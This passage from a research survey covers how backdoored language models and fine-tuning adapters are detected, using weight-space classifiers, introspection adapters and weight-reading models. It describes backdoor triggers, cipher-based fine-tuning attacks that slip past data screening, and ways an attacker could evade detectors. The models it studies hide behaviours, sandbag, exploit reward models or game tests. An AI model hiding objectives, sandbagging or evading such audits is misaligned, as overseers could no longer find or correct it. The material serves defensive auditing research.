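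The comparison with PEFTGuard is less conclusive because PEFTGuard was limited partly by the hardware. Each adapter takes up about 4 GiB in PEFTGuard's format, so holding all 850 training examples in memory at once would have required 3.3 TiB, and the machines had about 120 GiB. Pitzalis and colleagues instead loaded the files one at a time and stopped training after 24 hours, when the network had been through the data almost three times. Z-PEFT needed 31 minutes for the whole procedure. Z-PEFT is clearly the better choice for someone with similar computing resources, but a fully trained PEFTGuard might have narrowed the gap. *PEFTGuard* reports successful transfer to unseen attacks, ranks and adapter types.

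Z-PEFT's accuracy figures, such as 97.9 per cent on familiar kinds of adapter, are also higher than a real audit would achieve. Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold using the number of trojaned adapters in the test set. If there were 25, they flagged the 25 adapters with the highest scores. Someone who downloads adapters from a hub does not know how many are trojaned. This problem does not affect the AUC figures, because AUC does not depend on a threshold.

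Neither Pitzalis and colleagues nor Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested against an attacker who knows about the detector and trains the adapter to evade it. Such an attacker could add a training penalty that moves the singular values from, say, (10, 1, 1, 1) towards (5, 5, 5, 5). Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues expect that this would make the trojan less effective, but leave open by how much. PEFTGuard's developers tried several adaptive attacks and report that it withstood them, which is encouraging, but an attacker could try others.

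### Changing the base model

Lelle asked how well a much simpler detector would transfer to a different base model. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B into a filter that labels prompts as harmless or as prompt injections, which are attempts to give a model unauthorised instructions. The trojan made the filter label any malicious prompt as harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a phrase written like a citation of an internet standard. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 ordinary ones was enough to make the trigger work every time.

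These adapters changed 196 matrices, including those in the feed-forward blocks. For each matrix, Lelle divided the Frobenius norm of the update by the square root of the number of entries to correct for the matrix's size. The detector is the standard deviation of these 196 values, which measures how unevenly fine-tuning changed the parts of the model. It perfectly separated 30 trojaned adapters from 4 clean ones.

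With 4 clean adapters among 34, perfect separation is very unlikely to be luck. But the lowest trojaned value was only about 1 per cent above the highest clean one, a smaller gap than the range among the clean adapters. If a few more clean adapters had been tested, some could easily have had values above the lowest trojaned one.

The detector failed on Qwen 2.5 7B. Its AUC dropped to about 0.65 on 4 clean and 19 trojaned adapters, and none of Lelle's 19 candidate statistics scored above 0.70. It failed because changing the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples, affected the statistic more than adding a trojan did. The trojan shifted the statistic by only a quarter of the clean adapters' standard deviation, compared with about four standard deviations on the smaller model.

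Weak trojans do not explain the failure on the 7B model, although some of its adapters had so few poisoned examples that their trojans hardly worked. With 15 poisoned examples, the trojan succeeded 96 per cent of the time on the 7B model, yet the average value of the statistic was the same as for clean adapters. The same number of examples produced a success rate of only about 31 per cent on the 1.5B model, where the trojan was easier to detect.

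On Llama 3.2 1B, the original statistic scored 0.56, while several others, such as the average norm, perfectly separated the clean adapters from the trojaned ones. The perfect separation is weak evidence because there were only three adapters of each kind. A statistic unrelated to trojans would separate the six perfectly one time in ten, counting cases where either group scores higher.

Even on one base model, the right threshold depended on the adapter's rank. The threshold for rank 16 missed every trojaned adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter of rank 32. This is easy to fix because the file that comes with an adapter states its rank, and using a separate threshold for each rank again separated trojaned from clean adapters perfectly. Differences between base models are a harder problem, because no threshold worked well on Qwen 7B.

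Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found a similar dependence when they averaged their five statistics over all the matrices in each of 2,104 adapters for Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The base model explained more of the variation than the presence of a trojan did. They conclude that trojaned adapters do not form one universal cluster, and that using their detector on a new model family requires labelled adapters from that family.

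Lelle also disputes the theory behind the spectral features, which is that a trojan appears as one dominant direction. On Qwen 1.5B, the measures of spectral concentration had AUCs of 0.52 to 0.64. But the average entropy of the feed-forward updates had an AUC of 0.92 and was lower in trojaned adapters, as the theory predicts. Still, the size of the updates was a better guide than their shape in this experiment, whereas Z-PEFT relied more on shape.

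One possible reason is that the two detectors examined different parts of the model. To locate the trojan, Lelle ran a trojaned adapter on inputs with the trigger and replaced some of its intermediate values with those from a clean adapter. Doing this for one type of feed-forward matrix in layers 18 to 21 cut the trojan's success rate from 73 to 3 per cent. The same replacement in the value matrices never brought it below 47 per cent. The adapters in PADBench do not change the feed-forward matrices, so results on it do not show whether Z-PEFT would work on adapters like Lelle's.

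A detector that runs the model transferred better to other models. Lelle added a few dozen phrases to the start of malicious prompts and checked whether any of them made the filter fail unusually often. The threshold set on Qwen 1.5B also correctly classified every adapter tested on Qwen 7B and Llama 1B, though each of those tests included only one clean adapter. But on Qwen 1.5B, the AUC fell from 1.0 to about 0.92 when none of the phrases resembled the trigger, and reading weights is attractive because it doesn't require guessing the trigger.

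### Language models without adapters

There is less evidence on language models whose trojans are in their full weights, and some of it is negative. In image classifiers, a trojan can make the target class's row of the final weight matrix stand out from the others. Hussain, Rabin and Alipour (2024), in *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code*, looked for this signature in versions of four language models trained on computer code (CodeBERT, PLBART, CodeT5 and CodeT5+). The models classified programs by whether they had a security flaw, or pairs of code snippets by whether they did the same thing. The triggers were renamed variables or lines of code that have no effect.

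Hussain and colleagues plotted the distribution of the final-layer weights for each class and found no shift in the trojaned class. They then froze all the pretrained weights and trained only the final layer, which should have forced the trojan into that layer. They still found no clear shift, even in models where the trigger worked more than 60 per cent of the time.

They suggest that larger models spread a trojan over more weights, and that triggers in code are subtler than the image filters used in the earlier work. Spreading can't be the whole explanation, because the trojan couldn't spread to other weights in the frozen models. The study also tested only one signature, by comparing plots, and did not train a classifier on a labelled population of models. It shows that a signature found in image models does not carry over to these code models, but a trained classifier might have found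 a different one.

TrojAI's results on language models are better, but they come from models with narrow tasks. On round 15's question-answering models, a classifier using summary statistics of the weights had an AUC of 0.95, close to the 0.97 of linear weight classification. Reese and colleagues list that classifier's results for rounds 12 to 18, none of which involved a general-purpose language model. The programme could not start work on such models until Meta released LLaMA's weights in February 2023.

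In a later round, the organisers asked teams to remove trojans from large language models. They scored each attempt by multiplying the fraction of the trojan's success it eliminated by the fraction of the model's general ability it preserved. A perfect repair would score 1, and the best entry on the leaderboard scored 0.52. So even if a classifier correctly flagged a trojaned model, the owner would still have no reliable way to repair it.

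Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem and consider traditional detection methods obsolete for them, because there are so many possible text inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. These are mainly problems for methods that search for a trigger, and a weight-space classifier doesn't search for one. However, weight-space classifiers perform worse on larger networks, as Lelle's results illustrate on Qwen 7B, which is far smaller than a frontier model.

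## Can a model be trained to describe what a weight change does?

A weight-space classifier gives an adapter a score, but an auditor who sees a high score still has to find out what the adapter does. Several research groups have therefore trained language models to describe the effect of a weight change in words. Like a classifier's, their training data consist of many weight changes with known effects, but the label for each change is a sentence, such as "I downplay fire risks", instead of "trojaned" or "clean".

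The three main methods run the changed model, which weight-space classifiers don't do. They add the weight change to a language model, ask the resulting model a question such as "What topic were you trained on?", and use its answer as the description. The auditor doesn't have to guess a trigger, but the description depends on what the changed model outputs.

### Hidden topics and news headlines

It is hard to work out how an unfamiliar fine-tuned model differs from its base model, but easy to make a fine-tuned model that differs in a known way. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, built a method on this asymmetry, called Diff Interpretation Tuning. They made thousands of fine-tuned models with known differences, then trained a single LoRA adapter that makes any of these models describe its own difference. Training minimises

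L(A) = −(1/n) Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | qᵢ; M + δᵢ + A)

Here M is the base model, δᵢ is the weight difference of the i-th fine-tuned model, qᵢ is the question, yᵢ is the correct answer, and A is the adapter, the only part that training changes. Suppose the correct answer is "Harry Potter", with each word a single token. If the model gives "Harry" a probability of 0.5 and then "Potter" a probability of 0.9, the loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.9 ≈ 0.80. Raising the first probability to 0.9 lowers the loss to 0.21.

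The sum M + δᵢ + A can be read in two equivalent ways, since the order of addition doesn't matter. M + δᵢ is the fine-tuned model, which A makes describe itself, or M + A is an interpreter that takes δᵢ as input. Goel and colleagues load the weight difference this way because a copy of M can already use changes to M's weights, so the method needs no special encoder.

For their first experiment, they made 4,760 rank-1 weight differences. Each one made the model refer to a particular topic, such as the NBA, when a message began with "Your SEP code is" followed by the correct three digits. If the digits were wrong or missing, the model answered much as the base model would. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of the differences and tested it on the other 100, whose topics were not in the training set. Another language model rated how close each answer was to the true topic, from 1 (little or no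 relation) to 5 (nearly identical).

| Method | Average score, Qwen3-4B | Average score, Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the topic without the adapter | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| Twenty ordinary questions | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Twenty ordinary questions with the trigger | 4.73 | 4.62 |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | 4.76 | 4.82 |
| The same adapter on full-parameter fine-tuning | 2.75 | 4.58 |

The adapter did as well without the trigger as asking twenty questions did with it, but it needed many labelled examples. On Qwen3-4B, its score rose from 3.24 after training on 72 weight differences to 4.73 after training on 1,165. By contrast, Huster and colleagues generally needed about 50 models to train a linear classifier.

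A commenter on the LessWrong post *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* objected that the triggers all had the same form, so the adapter might have learned to imitate that form and then name whatever topic came up. That method would not work on a model with an unknown kind of trigger. Goel and colleagues' results with a different trigger weaken this objection. When they replaced the code with an invisible character, the adapter still scored 4.66 with the character at the start of the message and 4.58 with it in a random position. But they did not test triggers that depend on meaning, such as a subject of conversation.

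In the second experiment, Goel and colleagues trained each of 8,860 weight differences on 100 made-up news stories about one event, taking care that no sentence in the stories gave away the headline. A new adapter then had to produce a whole sentence, the headline, from a weight difference. It scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B and 4.56 on Gemma3-4B. Asking the fine-tuned model for a story and summarising it scored 3.65 and 4.11. Much of this information was therefore available without the adapter.

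Each adapter had learned to extract only one kind of fact and could not do the other's task. On Qwen3-4B, the topic adapter scored 1.25 on news headlines and the news adapter scored 1.22 on topics, close to the scores without an adapter.

The method also failed to reveal triggers. Goel and colleagues trained adapters to report the three digits of the code instead of the topic, and these adapters got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. The researchers suspect that triggers are harder to find than behaviours. They compare the problem to reading a short program that prints "yes" only for an input with a certain cryptographic hash. A reader can see that the program can print "yes", but finding the input that makes it do so is impractical. If they are right, an auditor could learn what a trojan does without being able to set it off to confirm the finding.

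### One adapter for hundreds of behaviours

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) extended the method to a larger model and much more varied training data. They used the same loss with 682 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.3 70B, in eight categories. Some had harmless quirks, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context. Others had backdoors, gave harmful advice, followed crude rules of thumb, or answered certain questions correctly only if the user supplied a password. Each model came with a first-person description of its behaviour. They trained the adapter used in most of the tests on the 598 models in six of the categories.

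The adapter might have learned to rely on accidental clues in the fine-tuning data instead of information about the behaviour. To reduce this risk, Shenoy and colleagues removed explicit mentions of the rules of thumb from the training answers, mixed in ordinary conversations, and included prompts with the wrong trigger.

They added a second training stage to discourage invented descriptions. They collected the adapter's answers on models it had not seen and had a language model rate each answer's accuracy from 1 to 10. They then paired answers rated at least 7 with answers rated at least 2 points lower, and used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to make the better answer in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. This improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of behaviour.

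The most demanding tests used AuditBench, a set of 56 models built by other researchers. Each model has one of 14 hidden behaviours and was further trained not to admit to it. One behaviour is subtly furthering Russia's geopolitical interests, which would count as a secret loyalty. An AI agent questioned each model with the help of an auditing tool and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right in 59 per cent of investigations with the introspection adapter, 53 per cent with the next-best tool, and 44 per cent with the best of the earlier white-box tools.

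The lead of six percentage points over the next-best tool is modest. It amounts to about three of the 56 models, and those models share only 14 behaviours. Shenoy and colleagues also chose the six training categories that gave the best overall performance, which may have raised the result slightly. But the adapter clearly works on models unlike those it learned from. Used without the agent, it produced at least one correct description for 50 of the 56 models.

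### An attack concealed by encryption

Some developers let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, and these developers check the training data for harmful content. An attacker can get past this check by first teaching the model a cipher with harmless examples, then training it on harmful requests and answers written in that cipher. The model then behaves normally in plain text but complies with harmful requests that are encrypted.

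Shenoy and colleagues made nine such models, using 20,000 harmless examples and 317 harmful ones for each. The introspection adapter's training had included no ciphers and no models trained to stop refusing requests. The researchers asked each model a fixed set of questions with the adapter attached, then had another language model condense the answers into five guesses, repeating the condensing step five times per model. At least one guess was right in 57.8 per cent of these runs, and the method identified the behaviour at least once for seven of the nine models.

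The correct guesses said that the model complied with harmful requests, but none mentioned encryption. Shenoy and colleagues expected this, because the names of the ciphers appeared only in users' messages and fine-tuning had not trained the model to produce them. An auditor would learn that someone had weakened the safeguards but not how to demonstrate it.

One published example shows how much uncertainty can remain after a success. The correct guess, that the model follows requests without questioning them, was second on a list of five. The first was that the model discourages people from seeking emergency medical care, which is a common false report by the adapter. The fourth was that it refuses harmful requests inconsistently, and the fifth that it is uniformly negative. Someone who didn't know the answer would have had to test all five.

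### Symptoms without the objective

The test most like a search for a hidden objective used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of a reward model, which scores answers during training. The model's many habits all served this goal, which it had also been trained to conceal. Shenoy and colleagues asked the model 100 general questions about its behaviour. Its answers revealed 16 of 52 behaviours with the adapter and 2 without it. The model had generalised to one of the 16 rather than learning it directly.

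None of the answers said that the model was trying to obtain a high score from the reward model. This may be a gap in the adapter's training, because each training example was labelled with one main behaviour, and none came from a model in which dozens of behaviours served a common purpose. An auditor could still find the 16 behaviours useful and might infer the goal from them. But for a secret loyalty, the equivalent result would be a list of odd preferences without the principal's name.

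The evidence is weaker still for models that sandbag, meaning that they deliberately perform below their ability on a test. The UK AI Security Institute trained two Llama-based models to do this for an exercise in which a separate team tried ten detection methods, none of which reliably identified the sandbagging models. Shenoy and colleagues' adapter described some form of sandbagging in 33.0 per cent of its answers about these two models, compared with 15.8 per cent for AuditBench models that did not sandbag.

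Most of the descriptions were wrong in their details. They typically said that the model would answer a certain kind of question incorrectly unless the user supplied a password. That was the pattern in the adapter's training set, but neither model behaved that way. Shenoy and colleagues therefore counted any claim of deliberate underperformance as a hit. For this test they also used a different adapter, trained on seven categories, because training on examples of sandbagging improved the result.

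They warn that the adapter may have reacted to some other feature that the two models shared with its sandbagging examples, such as their training method or style of answering. They had no harmless fine-tuned versions of Llama 70B to use as a control, and the rate of false claims might vary widely between models. If the two rates held for other models, which is a generous assumption, an answer that describes sandbagging would roughly double the odds that the model sandbags, raising a prior probability of 10 per cent to about 19 per cent. Further answers from the same model would add less evidence, because they could share the same error.

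### Behaviours already in the base model

In all these tests, fine-tuning added the behaviour to a base model that the adapter had already learned from. A trojan or goal acquired during pretraining would already be in the base model.

Shenoy and colleagues simulated this case with two AuditBench models. One gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback, and the other writes code that passes tests without solving the underlying problem. Direct questioning revealed neither behaviour. The team used each model as the base for new fine-tuned models and trained an adapter to report only the behaviours that the new fine-tuning added. They then removed the added behaviours and questioned the original model with the adapter attached.

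The adapter revealed the original behaviour in 8 per cent of answers for one model and 10 per cent for the other, compared with 22 and 26 per cent when the same behaviours were introduced after the adapter's training. The lower rates for the original behaviours are unsurprising, since a behaviour present in every training example does not help to tell one example from another. It is more surprising that the adapter reported them at all, because it had never been rewarded for doing so.

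This is encouraging for audits that have no clean base model, but the simulated conditions were favourable. Both behaviours came from fine-tuning on transcripts that demonstrated them, and a goal acquired during pretraining could be more diffuse. When Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to the original Llama model, it made up many of the behaviours it described, drawing on the adapter's training examples.

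### Larger models and small adapters

Introspection adapters do better on larger models, whereas the weight-space classifiers in the previous section tended to do worse. Shenoy and colleagues trained adapters on three sizes of Qwen3 and tested them on new behaviours from familiar categories. The share of correct answers rose from 37.7 per cent with 600 million parameters to 77.3 per cent with 14 billion. Without an adapter, it stayed below 10 per cent at every size. They consider the increase in model size their most important improvement on Diff Interpretation Tuning.

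More varied training data also helped. On Qwen3-14B, increasing the number of training categories from one to seven raised accuracy on familiar kinds of behaviour from 20.5 to 64.4 per cent. On AuditBench, accuracy rose from 1.9 per cent with one category to 10.0 per cent with five, then levelled off. A developer worried about a specific failure could add examples of it to the training data, but adding more categories may not be enough to detect a kind of objective nobody has thought of.

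A very small adapter, with rank 1 and changing only one layer, achieved 68.9 per cent of the performance of a rank-16 adapter covering every layer. Shenoy and colleagues also examined a model that attaches a safety warning to each sentence. When the model answered questions about itself, its activations contained signals for words related to warnings even without an adapter, but these signals faded before the final layers. With the adapter, they persisted and reached the output.

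So the adapter probably brings out information that the changed model already computes, rather than decoding the weights from scratch. This may explain why larger models do better, since they may have more of this information. It also means that the adapter depends on the model computing something recognisable about the behaviour when asked a general question. A trigger-dependent objective could be inactive at that moment, although the results on hidden topics show that this does not always prevent detection.

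### Loading an update into a separate reader

Chen, Lin and Shao (2026), in *Imprint Reader*, published in September 2026, trained all the weights of a reader model instead of a small adapter. The Reader starts as a copy of Qwen3-14B, the same model that the updates modify. For each training example, they add a frozen weight update to the Reader, ask it what has changed, adjust the Reader's own weights, and remove the update. The loss for an update Δθₖ with the correct description k is

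L = −log p(k | m; θ_R + Δθₖ)

where θ_R stands for the Reader's weights and m for the question, chosen from a pool of 224 that contain no hint of the answer. Chen and colleagues present this as a reversal of the earlier approach, because the Reader describes an update instead of a fine-tuned model describing itself. For weight changes that simply add together, however, it is the same calculation. The substantive differences are that they train the whole Reader and include control examples.

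A quarter of the examples in each training batch are controls. Half of these add no update, and the other half add random noise. The correct answer for both is that the update contains no new knowledge or behaviour. The other examples come from 8,592 updates that teach a fact and 8,592 that teach a behaviour, such as a way of framing an answer or a preference in making decisions. Chen and colleagues kept a fact only if the model could answer a question about it after the update but not before, and they screened the behaviours for a similar effect. This screening means that the Reader's failures can't be explained by updates that taught nothing.

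They tested the Reader on 100 new updates of each type and generated 100 descriptions of each update. They counted an update as a success if a judge found that at least one description conveyed the complete fact or behaviour. The success rate, called Pass@100, was 16 per cent for behaviours and 2 per cent for facts.

The Reader therefore described 16 of the 100 behaviours correctly at least once in 100 attempts, and never described the other 84 correctly. The total number of correct descriptions could be anywhere from 16 to 1,600 out of 10,000, or 0.16 to 16 per cent, depending on how many were right for each of the 16 behaviours. An auditor also couldn't use pass@100 to pick out the correct descriptions, because the judge has to know the real behaviour to score them.

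A second test gives firmer evidence that the Reader uses the particular update it receives. Chen and colleagues measured how probable the correct description was with the matching update, with no update, and with an update for a different item of the same type. Compared with no update, the matching update lowered the loss by 0.223 per token and the wrong update lowered it by 0.097, so almost half the gain did not depend on having the right update. The remaining difference of 0.126 made each token of the correct description about 13 per cent more probable, on average, with the matching update than with the wrong one. The signal is real but weak, which fits the Reader's poor results when it has to write the description itself.

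The signal might be more useful for testing a list of suspicions. Given a description, Chen and colleagues can calculate how each of the Reader's weights would have to change to make that description more probable. They used these calculations to choose which rows of the original model's weight matrices to set to zero. The original model refused 57.9 per cent of harmful requests. It refused 64.1 per cent after an edit based on a description about maintaining safety boundaries, and 55.4 per cent after an edit based on a description about relaxing them. An auditor with a list of possible principals could compare the probabilities of descriptions that name each one, but Chen and colleagues tested the Reader for editing models and did not test it for this kind of audit.

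### Descriptions of behaviour that isn't there

A describer can wrongly give a detailed and plausible account of a behaviour the model doesn't have, which may mislead an auditor more than a false high score from a classifier would. Shenoy and colleagues list a high rate of false reports among the main limitations of their adapter. It tends to describe behaviours from the adapter's training set even when the model it is reading doesn't have them.

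AuditBench can't measure this problem, because all 56 of its models have a hidden behaviour. It may even give higher scores to adapters that tend to predict harmful behaviour. When Shenoy and colleagues added harmless role-play models to the adapter's training data, its success rate on the misaligned AuditBench models fell from 40.5 to 25.6 per cent. They suggest that so many harmless examples made the adapter less likely to predict harmful behaviour. If so, some of the 40.5 per cent may have come from a general tendency to predict harm, which would cause false alarms on clean models.

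*Imprint Reader* tries to solve this problem directly by including empty and random updates as controls. The Reader's loss on these controls fell quickly during training, which Chen and colleagues attribute to the correct answers having a fixed form. But random noise is an easy control because it looks nothing like the result of training. An auditor needs to know what the Reader would output when asked whether an ordinary, harmless fine-tuned model has a hidden objective.

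Asking narrower questions may also help. Shenoy and colleagues trained one adapter on yes-or-no questions about whether a model had a specified behaviour, and it answered more than 90 per cent of them correctly. An auditor could use one adapter to suggest behaviours and another to check them, but the check would be weaker if both adapters made the same mistakes.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking a model's report of a decision by comparing the parts of the network that the decision and the report depend on, without relying on the report's content. The experiment used 32 pairs of adapters, with one in each pair trained to report a model's decisions faithfully and the other to report them unfaithfully. In the faithful models, the decision and the report depended on similar parts of the network. In the unfaithful ones, the decision depended most on layer 49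 and the report on layer 38. The method needs prompts that make the model show the behaviour in question, and an auditor looking for an unknown trigger may not have any.

Running the changed model creates a further risk, because an attacker could train it to give false reports when an adapter is attached. The AuditBench models had been trained not to admit their behaviours, and the adapter overcame that training, but an attacker with a copy of the adapter could train against it directly. *LoRAcles* (De Schamphelaere, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) instead uses interpreters that take adapter weights as input and answer questions about them without running the changed model, which is much closer to a pure weight-space method. The paper reports the best results so far on AuditBench and some success in describing triggers that depend on meaning. But the interpreters also invent behaviours, even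 though they don't run the changed model, and at present they reveal only the most prominent changes.

### Why the results differ so much

The headline figures range from nearly perfect scores to 2 per cent, partly because they measure different things.

| Test | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Goel and colleagues, hidden topics, Qwen3-4B | Average rating of one answer, from 1 to 5 | 4.76 |
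| Shenoy and colleagues, familiar categories, Qwen3-14B | One answer names the right kind of behaviour | 64.4% |
| Shenoy and colleagues, AuditBench, Qwen3-14B | One answer names the right kind of behaviour | 10.0% |
| Shenoy and colleagues, AuditBench, Llama 3.3 70B | At least one of an agent's ten guesses is right | 59% |
| Chen and colleagues, behaviours, Qwen3-14B | At least one of 100 descriptions is complete | 16% |
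| Chen and colleagues, facts, Qwen3-14B | At least one of 100 descriptions is complete | 2% |

Model size can't explain the whole gap. On Qwen3-14B, Shenoy and colleagues' adapter was right in 64.4 per cent of single answers, while Chen and colleagues' Reader scored 16 per cent with 100 attempts at each behaviour. Both tests used new examples of the kinds of behaviour seen in training, so unfamiliar behaviour doesn't explain the gap either.

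The judges' standards account for some of the difference. Shenoy and colleagues' judge accepted "I sandbag on math problems" as a description of a model that underperforms in number theory, and "I have issues with response length" as a description of one that writes answers that are too long. Chen and colleagues' judge would probably have rejected both as incomplete.

The tasks also differed in difficulty. Goel and colleagues' adapter always had to name a topic, which narrowed the possible answers before it read any weight difference. The Reader had to cover both facts and behaviours, and many of the behaviours were subtle tendencies in reasoning or decision-making. Some of the quirks in Shenoy and colleagues' study were much more obvious.

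The strength of the fine-tuning probably matters as well. Chen and colleagues made each update from eight examples in 64 small training steps. Shenoy and colleagues typically used 1,500 to 2,000 examples for a backdoor, and Goel and colleagues used 270 with a learning rate 50 times higher than Chen and colleagues'. Light training may change behaviour while leaving a weaker signal in the weights for a describer to detect. The drop to 2.75 on Qwen3-4B under full-parameter fine-tuning is consistent with this. Goel and colleagues used a much lower learning rate there, and the topic was still clear from the model's answers when they asked twenty questions with the trigger. But Gemma3-4B scored 4.58 under the same conditions, so a low learning rate doesn't always hide the behaviour. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to run an introspection adapter and the Reader on the same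 updates and score both with the same judge.

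## Can a general-purpose language model read another network's raw weights?

The interpreters in the previous section first had to train on hundreds or thousands of weight changes with known effects. A general-purpose language model could skip that step if it could read the weights directly. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) report in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that one already can, at least for small networks. The MIT team printed the 17,253 weights of a network that plays a simple video game and asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra which game the network played. Astra, which had no tools and couldn't run the network, correctly answered Breakout with 99 per cent confidence.

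Takehi and colleagues use the term "weight-space programming" for a language model reading, repairing and writing weights. Astra also identified the game for three other networks, and the shape that each of three small image generators had learned to draw. Within days, other researchers began to repeat the experiments and dispute what they meant.

### What the first layer gives away

The game test was easier than it sounds because the prompt explained the networks' inputs. Each network took in a 10-by-10 board with five channels, which the prompt labelled by role, such as "agent" or "moving objects", so every weight in the first layer belonged to a known square and a known kind of object. In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of Python to measure the overall size of the 32 weights leaving each square and plot the results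 as a heatmap. The map for Breakout shows the agent as a horizontal line along the bottom, where the paddle moves, and the map for Pac-Man shows the maze.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026), from a group at the Alan Turing Institute, attributes the pattern to squares that an object never visits. These squares have no effect on training, so their weights stay near their small starting values. In the group's three-day sprint, Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both named the right game in 12 of 12 runs. When the group shuffled the weights within each matrix, both models fell to chance, so their answers did depend on the weights.

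Goworek and colleagues then trained networks on three games they had set up themselves. One was Whac-A-Mole. Astra found its nine holes and named the game correctly in all three runs, but it said the agent collects moles by stepping on them, when the agent has to hit them with a separate action. In another game, a falling asteroid dodges bullets from a spaceship. Astra described the layout almost exactly, but it missed that the ship fires the bullets and called the game Frogger all three times.

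Astra went further in one answer, about a shooting game whose agent can't leave the middle row. In one of three runs, it inferred that "up" and "down" must fire at targets, because their weights were too strong for actions that did nothing. Astra didn't infer this in the other two runs. Auditors need this kind of inference because they want to know what a model will do, not just which inputs it attends to.

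Language models are much better at reading networks that a language model has written. Astra wrote the weights of a Breakout network directly, without training, and only 815 of the 20,486 were non-zero. Working separately, Astra and Claude each translated the network into a Python program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 positions tested. The network was a hand-designed rule written as weights, whereas in a trained network nearly every weight typically has some effect.

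### Picking out a sycophant

The experiment closest to a search for a hidden objective used pairs of small language models, versions of Gemma 3 270M. One model in each pair was sycophantic, meaning it tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Astra failed to identify the sycophantic model from the weights alone in all four attempts. Takehi and colleagues then gave Astra a tool that showed attention patterns (how strongly each token draws on earlier ones) for prompts that Astra wrote. With the tool, Astra identified the sycophantic model in all three pairs.

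That success is weak evidence, because three correct choices between two options happen by chance one time in eight, as *Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) points out. It also didn't involve reading weights, because the attention patterns come from running the model.

Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, got a better result with Claude Opus 5.5 on newly trained pairs of the same model. Claude picked the sycophantic model from the weights in all six runs, two for each of three pairs. If the runs were independent, guessing would do this well one time in 64. Claude could do calculations on the weights in Python but could not run the models. It also had the vocabulary and the embeddings, the numbers that represent each token, which could have helped it connect a weight change to particular words.

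Sycophancy has no trigger and affects many kinds of conversation, so this result is some evidence that a broad tendency can be visible in the weights. But Claude was told which tendency to look for and that exactly one model in each pair had it. An auditor usually has one model and no description of the fault.

### Sound arithmetic, borrowed meanings

A language model may also answer correctly from general knowledge rather than from the weights. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested this on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. Each prompt contained every weight, rounded to three decimal places, but no dataset or class names. Claude Opus 5.5 answered in a fresh session with no tools.

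Two of the networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Claude identified the dataset both times, with 90 and 92 per cent confidence. It cited a real pattern in the last layer, where the signs of many weights separate vehicles (outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 in CIFAR-10's usual order) from animals (outputs 2 to 7).

Ahmed then renumbered one network's outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7. This control, called a label permutation, changes only the order of the outputs, and the network's accuracy stayed at 82 per cent. A reader that had identified the classes from the visual features in the weights would have matched the names to the new order. Claude again grouped the four vehicle outputs together, but it interpreted them using the standard order, treating output 2 as birds, for example, instead of aeroplanes. All its interpretations of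 pairs of classes were wrong.

In this case and others, Claude got the arithmetic right but supplied the meanings from memory. It correctly inferred from one network's running averages that training had stopped after about three steps. By default, these averages move a tenth of the way towards each new value, so after three steps 0.9³, or about 73 per cent, of the starting value remains. But it identified all three networks trained on fast-food pictures as CIFAR-10 networks, and mistook Japanese characters for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It also described a satellite-image classifier with 99.6 per cent accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs, and gave the label "frog" to the output favoured by a feature that responds most to trees.

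Ahmed ran most conditions only once, including the label permutation, and did not test Astra. The question in that test also invited Claude to name a well-known dataset if the network resembled one, which may have encouraged the error. Kundu found a similar error in repeated runs. In all 15 runs on small language models, Claude said they had been trained on English, although two of the three had been trained on Python code or romanised Japanese. But it correctly identified all ten untrained networks as untrained, so it wasn't guessing about everything.

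The danger in an audit is that the language model reading the weights finds a real irregularity but gives it a familiar explanation. If the irregularity came from a loyalty to an obscure company, that explanation would probably be wrong, because there is no well-known example of such a loyalty.

### Looking for a poisoned model

To test auditing directly, Goworek and colleagues trained language models of 190 million parameters and poisoned some of them with Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor. They also trained small adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B. Astra could open the files of printed weights but couldn't run code. It was told that one of the two candidates was bad and had to identify which.

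| What Astra had to find | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| A model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| A model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 |
| An adapter that makes the model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| An adapter with a backdoor | 13 of 32, or 17 of 32 at a higher reasoning setting |

The perfect score depended on a side effect of the attack. A few special tokens that rarely occur in ordinary text had trained embeddings in the poisoned model but seemingly untrained ones in the clean model. Astra took these tokens for the trigger. Goworek and colleagues think the tokens probably came from the gibberish, which the attack draws from the whole vocabulary. An attacker who used ordinary sentences to train a loyalty into a model would not leave this clue.

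The second row is closer to tampering by an insider, who would start from a clean model and alter it slightly. Guessing would get at least seven out of ten right about 17 per cent of the time, so the result could easily be luck. Astra also gave the wrong explanation, mostly concluding that the poisoned model had learned to stop writing early.

Guessing would score 23 or more out of 32 about 1 per cent of the time, so luck is a less likely explanation for this result. But there were only two malicious adapters and two harmless ones, and Astra relied largely on where in the network each adapter made its biggest changes. That rule might not work on other adapters. Astra did not find a trigger or describe the malicious behaviour in any of these tests.

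### A reader trained for the job

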